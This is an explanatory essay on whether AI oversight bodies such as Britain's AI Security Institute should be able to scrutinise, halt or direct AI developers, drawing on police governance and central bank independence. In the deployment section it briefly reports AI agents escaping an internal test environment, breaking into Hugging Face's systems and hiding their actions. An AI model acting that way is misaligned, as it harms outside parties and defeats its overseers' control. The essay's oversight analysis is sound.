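# Operational independence and the power to halt or direct AI developers

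## Scrutinising, halting and directing: the question and its terms

Operational independence is the rule that an overseer may not decide how the organisation it oversees carries out its work. Police forces and central banks operate under versions of this rule, as do doctors and airlines, more loosely. An oversight body is a public body that monitors an organisation it does not run. It may question the people in charge, inspect their records and sometimes punish them. A rival idea, operational responsibility, emphasises that the operator must account for its decisions after making them.

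Governments now have to work out where this limit lies for developers, the companies that train advanced AI models (often called labs). Suppose a government institute tests a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and finds that it gives a novice real help in making a dangerous virus. The institute may have no power to order anything, and be able only to tell the company and the minister. Or the law might let it keep the model off the market, withdraw a model that is already there, or instruct the engineers on how to train the next one. The word "oversight" covers all of these, though they are very different powers.

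In late November 2026 the British institute warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the whole AI field rather than one model. It wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, and that no reliable evidence shows present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced that Burnham had asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible and had offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, but neither he nor the institute ordered a developer to do anything.

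### What AI safety institutes are

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first one in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. Ministers gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, as set out in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its staff were to test models, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers on a voluntary basis.

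The institute tests models in several ways. *Our First Year*, an account by its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, for its first anniversary, describes how staff ask a model hundreds of automated questions to gauge quickly what it can do. Specialists in particular threats then work through detailed scenarios with it. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble medical trials, the institute gives people such as novices or computer science students a potentially harmful task and measures whether access to the AI makes them better at it. The institute tested 16 models in its first year, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that cooperated.

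The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote from the start that the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any AI system as safe, and would hold no responsibility for decisions to release a model. A year later Ilott and Leung, writing from inside the institute, made the same point. They said its tests were not government safety certificates and that the companies were ultimately responsible for the safety of their models. The position is consistent, since a body that cannot stop a release does not have to answer for one. It also had a technical basis. Evaluations may miss the limits of what a model can do, as the department conceded, so a model that passes them may still be dangerous.

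Both of the best-known institutes have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept its initials, AISI. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said that it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change announced on 3 June 2025 according to Carvao (2025). CAISI remains inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Its tasks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks to national security. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance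 Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan.

Three years after the founding paper, British MPs still said that AISI was not a regulator. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), they praised its work but said that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when the public safety assessment differs from the company's own. The hard case is when the government's testers think a model is dangerous and the company's testers think it is fine, because someone then has to make the final decision. If both think it is dangerous, the company will probably hold it back without an order.

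### Where an order could take effect

Rough (2026) observes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that risks can arise at any of the several stages of a developer's work. An order to stop means something different at each stage.

Over weeks or months of training, computers adjust a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that determine how it responds. An overseer could stop a training run, delay it or limit its size. Engineers save copies of the weights as they go, so they can usually resume a run later, and the main effects of a pause are delay and idle machines. Knowing when to give the order is hard because the testers have only a half-finished model to examine.

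Deployment means putting a model to use. It is internal when only the developer's staff and systems can reach the model, but it can still affect people outside the company. Rough reports that in the summer of 2026, during an internal evaluation, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) running on an OpenAI model escaped the company's test environment and reached the internet. There they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. Developers also use internally deployed models to help build the next ones, the trend that alarmed AISI in its letter to Burnham. A law that covered only products on sale would not cover internal deployment. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on training, containment and internal deployment as one gap in British law, and the lack of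 any power to restrict or halt deployment as another.

External deployment begins when customers can reach the model, usually through a website or a connection to their own software. Because the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, the developer can withdraw the model quickly, cut off some users, or switch off one feature. A halt is easy at this stage, but it may also do the most damage, because other businesses and public services may have come to depend on the model.

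Some developers go further and publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it independently, and nobody can recall it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that such open-weight models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released, and it treated "irreversible release" as a separate problem. An order issued after publication can do little more than make the developer take down its own copy, so an overseer needs to have a say over open weights before they are published.

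Open weights also limit what halting a closed model can achieve. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them, a narrower gap than it measured through most of 2025. If that gap holds, an order that keeps a closed model off the market can be expected to delay public access to its hacking capabilities by some months, not to prevent it. After that, a comparable model may be free to download, quite possibly from a developer in a country where the order has no force. The delay may still be useful, for instance if software companies use it to repair the flaws that such a model would exploit.

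Developers draw similar distinctions in their own safety policies. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of a dozen companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison has separate headings for conditions that would halt deployment, conditions that would halt development, and the security of model weights. Security merits its own heading because theft releases the weights just as publication would. Companies with these policies already accept in principle that they might have to stop, but they judge for themselves whether the conditions for stopping have been met.

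### Five powers

An oversight body might hold five kinds of power. Their order, from scrutiny up to direction, reflects how much of the developer's judgement the overseer replaces. Powers higher in the order don't always cost the developer more. A direction to keep certain records might cost very little, whereas an order to halt a company's main product could ruin the company.

Scrutiny is the power to demand information, inspect, test, question and publish findings, without giving orders about the work. British MPs used it on the AI companies in October 2026, when they opened an inquiry with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. They put that evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from AISI (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major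 new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Scrutiny can include compulsion. A law might oblige a developer to hand over a model for testing, but that order would cover only access to the model, not building or selling it. AISI has no such power and depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out.

An overseer that makes a recommendation also tells the developer what it ought to do, but the developer may refuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposed federal framework for the United States, centres on this limit. OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment, whereas a rival framework includes a power to block or reverse deployments that fail. A developer that ignores a public warning still risks its reputation and, if harm follows, may fare badly in court. Advice is also harder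 to refuse when it comes from somebody with other powers. When a prime minister asks companies to work with an institute, they know that the government could propose a law instead.

Approval power is the power to forbid an activity until the overseer consents to it. It usually takes the form of licensing. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed an American regulator that would license frontier developers under a three-tier system, to ensure that their models pose no risk to the public or to national security before, during and after development. The defining feature of approval power is that the activity does not start if the overseer does nothing. The developer therefore has to provide evidence of safety, and an understaffed overseer can delay a whole industry without refusing anyone.

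A halt order is a binding order to stop or suspend an activity, which leaves the operator to choose how to fix the problem. Unlike under an approval requirement, work continues until the overseer steps in. The law may also require a trigger, meaning an event or finding that must exist before the overseer can make the order. The overseer then has the burden of showing that something is wrong. This makes a large difference for AI, because testers can show that a model does something dangerous by getting it to do so once, but they would have to try everything to show that it never will. Tests like those of AISI, which refuses to treat them as certificates, can therefore support a halt much better than an approval.

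A halt order is arguably more intrusive than approval power because it overturns a decision that the developer has already made and that other people may already rely on. One could argue the opposite, since approval power applies to every developer and every model, including harmless ones, while a halt order applies only to the model in question.

A direction is a binding order to carry out the work in a particular way, for example to leave certain data out of training or to use a named safety technique. A state that takes more control than this is no longer really an overseer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the extreme case, in which the state brings the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) into a single project that it runs directly. The state would then be the operator, and somebody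 else would have to oversee it.

| Power | Who decides | Who acts | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny | The developer decides about the work; the overseer decides what to ask and publish | The developer does the work; the overseer tests it | The developer for the model; the overseer for the accuracy of its findings |
| Recommendation | The developer, after hearing the advice | The developer | The developer, including for advice it ignored; the overseer for the quality of the advice |
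| Approval power | The overseer decides whether the activity may begin; the developer decides how to carry it out | The developer, once it has consent | The developer for the model; the overseer for having consented |
| Halt order | The overseer decides that the activity must stop; the developer decides on the repair | The developer stops, then repairs | The overseer for the losses that the stop causes; the developer for the fault and the repair |
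| Direction | The overseer | The developer, as instructed | The overseer for the method; the developer for applying it with care |

The developer does the work in every row, but who makes the decisions varies, and accountability shifts with them, though imperfectly. If a model hurts somebody after an overseer has approved it, the company will point to the approval, and the overseer will reply that it saw only what the company chose to show. Ilott and Leung's statement that companies are ultimately responsible for their models suits a body that can only scrutinise and recommend. The responsibility they describe is close to operational responsibility, except that under voluntary cooperation nobody can make a company account for itself. A body that can approve or halt also has its own decisions to answer for.

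### Telling a halt from a direction

Operational independence forbids directions but may or may not allow halts, so it is important to tell the two apart. The wording of an order is a poor guide, but two tests help. The choice test is whether the order leaves the developer more than one lawful way to comply. The responsibility test is who is responsible if compliance itself causes harm. Three invented orders show how the tests work.

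The first example, the order "stop serving this model", is a halt on both tests. Every halt removes the option of continuing, so the choice test depends on what the developer may do next. Here it may retrain the model, put a filter in front of it, offer customers an older model or abandon the product. If a clinic was using the model to sort urgent messages from patients, and some go unread on the day of the stop, the overseer has to justify stopping the model at all, and at such short notice. The developer answers for how it carried out the stop, for example whether it warned its customers, and for whatever it puts in the model's place.

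"Train it by method X" is just as clear a case of directing. Suppose X is removing all research on viruses from the training data. The developer has only one way to comply. If the new model then gives a doctor worse advice about an infection, the developer can fairly say that it did what the overseer told it to. It would still be at fault if it had applied X carelessly, but the overseer chose X.

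The order "do not serve it until it passes test T" falls between these. On its face it is a halt with a condition for ending it, and the developer may pass T in any way it likes. How much choice the developer has depends on T. Suppose the testers send the model 1,000 requests for help in growing a dangerous virus, many of them disguised. If the model has to refuse 900, the developer can probably pass in several ways, such as further training or a filter that catches suspicious requests. If it has to refuse all 1,000, perhaps only one known method will work, and that might be the removal of virus research that X required. The overseer has then given a direction without naming the method, or has imposed a ban if no method works.

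The order to pass T rules out every lawful way of building and offering the model that would fail. As T becomes stricter, the set of remaining options can only shrink. The order is a halt when many options remain, a direction when one remains, and a prohibition when none do. It can change from one to another without any change in its wording, and the overseer may not even notice, because the developer usually knows better which methods would pass. The options also depend on what T applies to. If T applies to the whole product, the developer may rely on filters or on checks of who its customers are. If T applies to the bare model, neither counts, so there are fewer options from the start.

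The result of the responsibility test is equally mixed for T. If a developer trains its model hard against those 1,000 requests, the model may refuse them all and then answer the next one. The developer chose to train this way, but the overseer drew its effort towards T by choosing that test. A model may also pass because the testing is weak. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that evaluators can underestimate a system's capabilities, and named this as a problem for the institute's research. If the overseer runs T itself and decides whether the model has passed, the order becomes a power to approve this one model, with the burden of proof on the developer.

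The two tests do not always give the same result. An order to keep a record of every conversation with the model leaves one way to comply, so it counts as a direction on the choice test. Yet if a hacker stole those records, most people would blame the company that failed to protect them. A legislature can also assign responsibility however it likes, for example by keeping a developer liable even when it follows an order exactly. The choice test is therefore the better guide to what kind of order has been given. The responsibility test is useful for showing what each side stands to lose, and therefore how each is likely to behave.

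A halt can also turn into a direction over time. Suppose the overseer halts a model and rejects three repairs that the developer proposes. The developer then asks what the overseer would accept. From then on the overseer is choosing the method, even though it has only issued a halt. The conditions for lifting a halt therefore matter as much as the conditions for imposing one.

### Independence from whom

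"Independence" can refer to two relationships that are easy to confuse. Operational independence is an operator's freedom from its overseer, such as a chief constable's from a politician or a developer's from AISI. The other is a regulator's freedom from ministers. When Ilott and Leung wrote that putting AISI on a statutory footing would help give it the "power and independence" it required, they meant AISI's independence, not that of the companies it tests. Either kind can exist without the other. A government could leave developers entirely free while tightly controlling its institute, or it could create a regulator that ministers cannot direct and that tells developers exactly what to do.

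The AI Security Institute (AISI) has little formal distance from ministers. It describes itself as a research organisation within the science department, which Burnham merged with the business department in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS*, 2026). Two months later Burnham and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, joined in announcing Jade Leung as the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leung was also to be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. AISI published its November letter because the Prime Minister asked it to, as the Prime Minister's Office acknowledged. None of this is improper for a research body. But if Parliament gave AISI a power to halt AI developers and changed nothing else, a minister could probably decide whether and when the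 institute used it.

It is debatable whether that would be bad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that the Government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, and a regulator that ministers cannot control is also to some extent beyond voters' control. Independence from the companies is another concern. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", and similar concerns arise outside the institute. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about ARIA, a public body that funds research. Its chair, Matt Clifford, intended to stay on while taking a lobbying role with Anthropic. Onwurah's letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this a clear conflict of interest.

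A police force is a public body that can arrest people, and politicians are kept out of its decisions largely for fear that they would turn it on their opponents. An AI developer is a private company and cannot arrest anyone, so if officials should stay out of its work, the reason must be different. Perhaps its engineers understand the model better than any official does, or a state should not run private businesses without good cause. The same rule might therefore need a separate defence in each case. Burnham said in November that the future of AI "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". That is an ordinary thing for a prime minister to say about an industry, but few people would want to hear one say it about a criminal investigation.

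## Police: who may tell a chief constable what to do

A chief constable runs each police force in England and Wales outside London, where the head of the Metropolitan Police is called the Commissioner. The usual understanding is that no politician may tell these officers whom to arrest or where to send their patrols. Parliament has never defined this rule. It grew largely out of two court cases, neither of which involved a politician giving the police an order.

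### Two cases and an argument

In *Fisher v Oldham Corporation* (1930), a man whom the Oldham police had wrongly arrested sued the town for false imprisonment. He argued that the town was the officers' employer, and so liable for their mistake, because a watch committee of local councillors oversaw the force. Mr Justice McCardie disagreed, holding that a constable was "a servant of the State" and that the committee had only limited powers of supervision. If the committee resolved to free a man whom an officer had just arrested for a serious crime, he said, the officer would have to ignore the resolution, and the chief constable would have to consider charging the councillors with conspiracy to obstruct justice. The High Court of Australia had similarly held in 1906 that the government of Tasmania was not liable for a constable's wrongful arrest.

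The other case began in 1966, when Raymond Blackburn, a former MP, told the Metropolitan Police that nearly all of London's casinos were breaking the law. The force replied that it had more urgent uses for its officers, and that helping him to prosecute would go against a policy decision. Blackburn asked the courts to make the Commissioner enforce the law. The Court of Appeal ruled against him in *R v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis, ex parte Blackburn* (1968), although by then the Commissioner had dropped the policy.

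In *Ex parte Blackburn*, Lord Denning, the presiding judge, said that courts should not tell a chief officer how to deploy his force or whether to pursue a particular inquiry. He also said that no minister or police authority (the local body overseeing a force) could tell the Commissioner to watch a certain place or prosecute a certain man. In the judgment's best-known words, the Commissioner was "answerable to the law and to the law alone".

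That answerability was fairly limited. According to a published digest of *Blackburn v Commissioner of the Police for the Metropolis*, a court may interfere only with a decision that no reasonable chief officer would make. Denning gave the example of a chief constable who told his officers never to prosecute thefts under £100, which he thought a court could overturn.

Put together, the two judgments support an argument along these lines:

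1. A constable's powers, such as the power of arrest, come from the law and belong to the office. No council or minister lends them out.
2. Someone who holds a power in this way must use it on their own judgement, and answers in court for misusing it.
3. An order from outside would replace that judgement, so the constable need not obey it.
4. A chief constable's decisions about investigations, arrests and deployment are uses of the same kind of power.
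5. Therefore no minister or local body may direct those decisions.

Critics say that this reads too much into *Fisher*. McCardie had to decide who pays for a wrongful arrest, which is a different question from who may give orders. A householder is not usually liable for a roofer's carelessness, but can still tell the roofer which roof to mend and when to stop. McCardie's example was an order to free a felon, which would have been a crime. It shows that a committee cannot order the police to break the law, but it is weak evidence about lawful orders, such as putting more officers on burglary. The Police Act 1964 changed the rule on payment by making chief constables liable for their officers' wrongs, with the money coming from police funds, but the wider doctrine survived.

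The argument that constables are free of orders because they hold an office is also weak. Constables take orders from sergeants and inspectors, and the law puts the whole force under the chief constable's "direction and control", so holding the office does not in itself rule out orders. The argument needs a separate reason to exclude orders from politicians, and it gives none. Denning's remark about ministers was not needed to decide the case, because no minister had tried to instruct the Commissioner.

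Laurence Lustgarten's *The Governance of Police* (1986) made a well-known attack on Denning's reasoning. In a thesis on Australia, which inherited much of this case law, Killey lists the misuse of precedents and an exaggerated view of the constable's office among the flawed foundations of police independence. The doctrine may still be right. Courts and governments have relied on Denning's words for more than half a century, and there can be good reasons for a rule even if its original legal basis was weak.

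### Northern Ireland: responsibility in place of independence

The best official discussion of those reasons is the 1999 report of the Independent Commission on Policing for Northern Ireland, chaired by Chris Patten, a former Conservative minister. The commission was designing a new police service after thirty years of political violence and had seen two opposite problems.

Before 1969 a minister in the Unionist government could in practice direct the Royal Ulster Constabulary. Many people regarded this as one cause of the violence, according to the commission's chapter *Accountability I*. The Police Authority, created in 1970 to oversee the force, had too little control. It could ask the chief constable for reports, but nobody was sure whether he had to report on operations, and it had no power to follow up his reports. Yet it controlled trivial matters so tightly that a local commander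 could not spend £100 on repainting a locker room without referring the matter upwards. Until 1999 the Authority also managed more than three thousand of the force's civilian staff, which the commission thought a serious flaw in a body meant to monitor the police.

The Authority told the commission that it could not pursue a matter once a chief constable called it operational. Patten's commissioners concluded in *Accountability II* that the phrase "operational independence" was "a large part of the problem". They accepted the two main arguments for it, that it reduces political influence and that it leaves decisions to the person who has the facts and the expertise. But they thought these arguments supported something narrower, which they called operational responsibility. Under this principle, the chief constable has the right and the duty to take operational decisions, and neither ministers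 nor the overseeing board may direct how, but no decision is exempt from inquiry afterwards.

Under both ideas, nobody may direct a chief constable during an operation. Afterwards, a chief constable who has responsibility must explain it, while one who claims independence can decline to. The commission was, if anything, stricter about directions than the old law. It wanted to repeal the minister's power to issue "guidance" to the police, because ministers should not even appear able to direct them.

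The commission also argued that a board that cannot investigate has no way to deal with a stubborn chief constable except to call for his retirement. Such an extreme power is hard to use, so it wanted the board to have lesser powers as well.

Parliament created the Northern Ireland Policing Board and gave it two of these lesser powers. Under section 59 of the *Police (Northern Ireland) Act 2000*, the Board can require the chief constable to report on any matter connected with policing, normally within a month. A majority of the members present must approve each demand. The Board's *Procedure for Requiring the Chief Constable to Submit a Report* (2012) lists three grounds on which the chief constable can object: national security, sensitive information about personnel, and prejudice to court proceedings that have already begun. On these grounds, the chief constable cannot refuse a demand outright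 but can refer it to a minister, who has 30 days to change it or set it aside. If disclosing information would put somebody in danger, the chief constable may give it to a small special committee and try to agree a summary for the full Board.

"It's operational" is not one of the listed grounds. The original list included a similar one. The explanatory notes to the 2000 Act mention a fourth ground, prejudice to the prevention or detection of crime, which a chief constable could have raised against almost any question about current police work. The *Police (Northern Ireland) Act 2003* deleted the original list, and the current list does not include the fourth ground.

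The Board's other power is to hold an inquiry. Patten's commission wanted the Board to be able to follow up a report with an inquiry into any aspect of policing, but section 60 of the 2000 Act allows one only if the matter is grave or the circumstances are exceptional. The Board must first consult the chief constable, and ministers can overrule it only on specified grounds. The inquiry sits in public unless the person conducting it decides that the public interest requires otherwise.

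This process takes time. If the chief constable refers a demand to a minister, the one-month time limit is paused until the minister decides, and the operation may be long over before the Board reads anything. That delay is tolerable when the aim is to learn lessons or assign blame, but the process does not help somebody whom the police are harming now, because section 59 gives the Board no power to suspend the operation while it waits.

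### England and Wales: the Policing Protocol and the coming reforms

England and Wales kept the older phrase. Since 2012 most areas have elected a police and crime commissioner, a politician who oversees the local force (the Metropolitan Police Commissioner is a police officer). In some areas a mayor does the job. The Home Office's *The Policing Protocol Order 2023* (2023) divides the work as follows.

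| Office | Main powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Police and crime commissioner | Sets the force's objectives and budget; appoints and can remove the chief constable outside London | Must not fetter the force's operational independence |
| Chief constable | Decides what to investigate, how to organise the force and whether to deploy officers | Must work within the budget, support the commissioner's plan and give the commissioner access to information |
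| Police and crime panel | Questions the commissioner; outside London, can veto a proposed local police tax or a candidate for chief constable by a two-thirds vote | Does not scrutinise the chief constable |
| Home Secretary | Sets national strategy and identifies national threats; has reserved powers to intervene and direct | May use the reserved powers only in exceptional circumstances |

The Home Office (2023) prepared the new Protocol after a review asked for a "brighter-line" around operational independence, but the line is still not very clear. The Protocol gives seven examples of what a chief constable controls, but says that the list is incomplete and that no statute defines the concept, which it describes as "fluid and context-driven". It also requires chief constables to keep their commissioners informed about operations so that commissioners can hold them to account. This is close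 in substance to Patten's operational responsibility, although a chief constable in a dispute could still appeal to the word "independent".

The Home Secretary's reserved powers are an exception to the ban on directions. According to the Home Office, they exist to prevent or reduce a risk to the public or to national security. The Home Secretary will use them to interfere with operational independence only if satisfied, on the police inspectorate's advice, that the force would otherwise fail or national security would suffer.

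The Teesdale Mercury's *Claims county will lose out if police reforms go ahead* (2026) reported in May that the government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028 and pass their powers to regional mayors or boards of council leaders. Wales will need its own system (Mansfield, *Could UK policing reforms provide a roadmap to devolved policing in Wales?*, 2026). After the change of prime minister in the summer, Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told MPs in September that the case for reform was unchanged, though the new government put more weight on devolution (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In November she announced about 200 Local Police Commands, with specialist services and a National Police Service above them. Each local commander will be accountable to elected officials and the community (Home Office, *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday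 crime*, 2026).

The proposal about dismissing chief constables matters more here. The government wants the Home Secretary to be able to remove them for poor performance and to send expert teams into failing forces. *Policing White Paper*, a response by the law reform charity JUSTICE, says the new powers need robust safeguards. It quotes Peter Fahy, a former chief constable of Greater Manchester, who fears that a future government could make the head of the national police service a political appointee and direct that person against a particular racial group.

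A power to dismiss a chief constable may work like a power to direct him. If he knows that the minister is angry about a protest and can end his career, he may do what the minister wants without being ordered to. Patten's commission let its board call for a chief constable's retirement only with the minister's approval, and gave the chief constable a right to respond. Requiring a second decision-maker's approval makes it harder to use dismissal as a threat. If the Home Secretary can act alone, the definition of poor performance will have to be the main protection against such threats.

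### Two failures in Ontario

Pressure of this kind had serious consequences at Ipperwash, a provincial park in Ontario, Canada. In September 1995 a group of Indigenous people occupied the park, which they said contained a burial ground. The provincial premier, Mike Harris, wanted them out quickly. On the night of 6 September, two days into the occupation, the Ontario Provincial Police marched on the protesters, and an officer shot and killed Dudley George, an unarmed protester.

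Sidney Linden, the judge who led the public inquiry, found in the *Report of the Ipperwash Inquiry* (2007) that Harris had not directed the police operation. Harris was entitled to think that the occupation was illegal and should end soon. But police officers attended a meeting where he made his impatience plain, and an officer working as a liaison in the government passed political information to the commander at the scene. Linden concluded that these contacts created an appearance of improper interference, and that the government's haste had narrowed its options when there was a case for waiting and negotiating.

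It is hard to say how much the pressure affected the commander's decisions. That uncertainty is part of the damage, because when politicians speak informally to the police during an operation, the public cannot tell afterwards who decided what. Linden recommended that ministers remain responsible for policy and that any directions they give be in writing and open to the public. A premier could still press for speed under this rule, but would have to do so on the record.

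Fifteen years after Ipperwash, the Toronto Police Services Board, the civilian body that oversees the city's force, made the opposite mistake. Toronto hosted a G20 summit in June 2010, and some protesters smashed windows and burned police cars. Over the weekend the police arrested more than 1,100 people, most of whom never faced charges. They also surrounded a crowd at a downtown junction and held it for hours in heavy rain.

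The Board asked John Morden, a retired appeal judge, to examine its own part in this. His *Independent Civilian Review into Matters Relating to the G20 Summit* (2012) found that the Board had asked far too few questions during the months of planning. Ontario law at the time barred a board from directing the chief of police on specific operational decisions or on the day-to-day running of the force. The Board's members believed that operations were outside their role, and they treated the ban on giving orders as a ban on asking questions too. As a result, the Board did not know enough about the plans to see whether its own policies covered mass arrests and detention.

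Morden's remedy was for the chief and the board to consult before major operations. The chief should tell the board when one is coming and discuss it with them. The board should then settle the objectives and priorities and check whether its existing policies are adequate. The chief draws up the operational plan. The board can question the plan, compare it with those objectives and give its opinion, but it may not dictate tactics or take command on the day.

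This consultation could become another Ipperwash, with politicians pressuring the police in a meeting room, particularly if the board's opinion is really an instruction. But the board Morden describes would speak as a body, weeks or months before an operation, when the chief still has time to disagree, and there would be a record of who said what. At Ipperwash, the pressure came during the operation and through a private channel. Early, recorded consultation probably protects the police better than silence from the board, since the Toronto board's silence protected nobody.

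### A hard case: facial recognition

Both judges relied on a distinction between policy, which an overseer may set, and individual operations, which it must leave alone. Live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a watchlist, is a good test of this distinction. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee began examining police use of such technology in November 2026 and noted concerns that it may be biased (Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026)).

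An overseer that distrusts the cameras might order the force to put a named man on the watchlist, or not to use the cameras at Saturday's march. Or it might adopt a general rule that the force may use them only to find people wanted for serious crimes, with signs to warn the public. Denning ruled out orders like the one about the named man. The order about Saturday is nearly as bad, because the overseer knows who will be marching, and a politician could switch the cameras off for friends and on for opponents. A general rule is safer because whoever writes it does not know whom it will help, and it will still apply when the other side marches.

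Who should write police policy is still disputed. Denning counted making policy among the chief constable's own powers, and Patten's ban on directing "how to exercise those functions" could be read to cover policies too. Ontario's current police law, in force since 2024, instead lets boards set policies but forbids them to direct specific investigations or the conduct of specific operations. English courts have insisted that the police have rules. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies left officers too much choice about whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court did not say that an outside overseer had to write the missing rules.

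An English overseer can also refuse to pay for the cameras, but that may not stop the police from getting them. In the 1980s the Northumbria Police Authority objected when the Home Secretary offered chief constables plastic bullets and tear gas from a central store, which bypassed local overseers. The authority lost in the Court of Appeal. The planned National Police Service would buy technology centrally, so local control through the budget may shrink further.

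The distinction can also fail when an overseer's rule decides an operational question. A rule against facial recognition "at gatherings of over 10,000 people in December" is in effect an operational order if only one such gathering is planned. A complete ban is general, but it also decides whether police can use the cameras when a child has been abducted and they think the cameras might find the kidnapper. One answer is to let the chief constable depart from the policy in an emergency and explain why afterwards. The overseer then gives up some control but gets a record of each exception.

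For a tactic that the police use every week, an overseer can reasonably set the policy and stay out of daily decisions. The line between policy and operations is much less useful for rare events. Toronto might host a G20 summit once in a generation, and any policy detailed enough to matter would in effect decide how to run that one operation. Morden's consultation suits such cases better, because the board can influence the plan without first proving that its concern is a matter of policy.

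## Central banks: setting the goal without choosing the means

The line between policy and operations is easier to draw for a central bank than for a police force. A central bank's main decision is where to set short-term interest rates. Raising them makes borrowing more expensive, which slows spending and then inflation, and cutting them does the reverse. Because the bank repeats this decision every few weeks, a government can set a goal for these decisions without intervening in any one of them.

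### Two kinds of independence

Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How independent should a central bank be?*, separated goal independence from instrument independence. A central bank has goal independence if it chooses its own aims, such as the rate of inflation it seeks. It has instrument independence if it alone decides how to use its tools to reach its aims, even if someone else chose those aims. They favoured instrument independence without goal independence. Bringing inflation down quickly after a shock makes output and jobs swing more, while doing so slowly leaves inflation high for longer, and they thought the bank should not settle this trade-off for itself. A clearly stated goal also gives others a standard to hold the bank to.

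Britain adopted roughly this arrangement four years later. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Bank must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. At least once a year, the Treasury must define "price stability" in a written notice, publish it and put it before Parliament. In 2003, it chose inflation of 2% a year. A committee of the Bank then sets interest rates. According to the Bank of England's *The BoE Act*, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) appoints four of the committee's members, and a Treasury observer may speak at its meetings but not vote.

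The 1998 Act also excluded monetary policy from the Treasury's older power to give the Bank directions. The section that did this is headed "Operational responsibility", the phrase that Patten's commission chose for chief constables a year later. The phrase suits the Bank quite well, since the committee has to publish its decisions, minutes showing how each member voted, and regular reports on inflation.

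A 2% target is not a direction under the choice test, because many different paths for interest rates could meet it. The target also leaves part of the goal open. If a jump in energy prices pushes inflation to 6%, the target alone does not settle whether the Bank should bring it back within one year or three, and thousands of jobs may depend on that choice. In practice, the Bank therefore makes part of the trade-off that Debelle and Fischer wanted to keep from it.

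### Why a government might tie its own hands

The main economic argument for letting central banks set interest rates is that governments find it hard to keep promises about inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it for monetary policy in 1983. Central bankers also know more about interest rates than ministers do, but that would justify taking their advice, not giving them the decision.

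Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire more people and output rises for a while. A government that has promised low inflation therefore has a reason to break the promise as soon as people have relied on it.

Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation that the public expects, both in per cent. The policymaker chooses π to make this loss as small as possible:

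L = π² + λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)²

The first term is the harm from inflation. In the second, b(π − πᵉ) is the extra output that surprise inflation produces, and k is how far the policymaker wants output to exceed its normal level. The weight λ measures how much the policymaker cares about output compared with inflation.

The public forms its expectation first, so the policymaker treats πᵉ as fixed. The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to π is zero:

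π + λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) = 0

The public can work this out too. Its expectation is correct only when πᵉ equals π, which removes the surprise and reduces the equation to π = λbk. The country then gets inflation of λbk and no extra output.

With λ = 1, b = 1 and k = 3, a policymaker bound by a rule to keep its promise of zero inflation has a loss of 0² + (0 − 3)² = 9. Without the rule, a policymaker whose promise the public believes would do better to create 1.5% inflation, which raises output by 1.5% and cuts the loss to 4.5. But people who foresee this will not expect zero inflation. If they expect 1.5%, the policymaker's best choice becomes 2.25%, and expected and actual inflation keep rising until both reach 3%, where still more inflation would do more harm than the extra output is worth. At that point the public's forecast is correct and the policymaker is making its best available choice,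 but the loss is 3² + 3² = 18, twice what it was under the binding promise.

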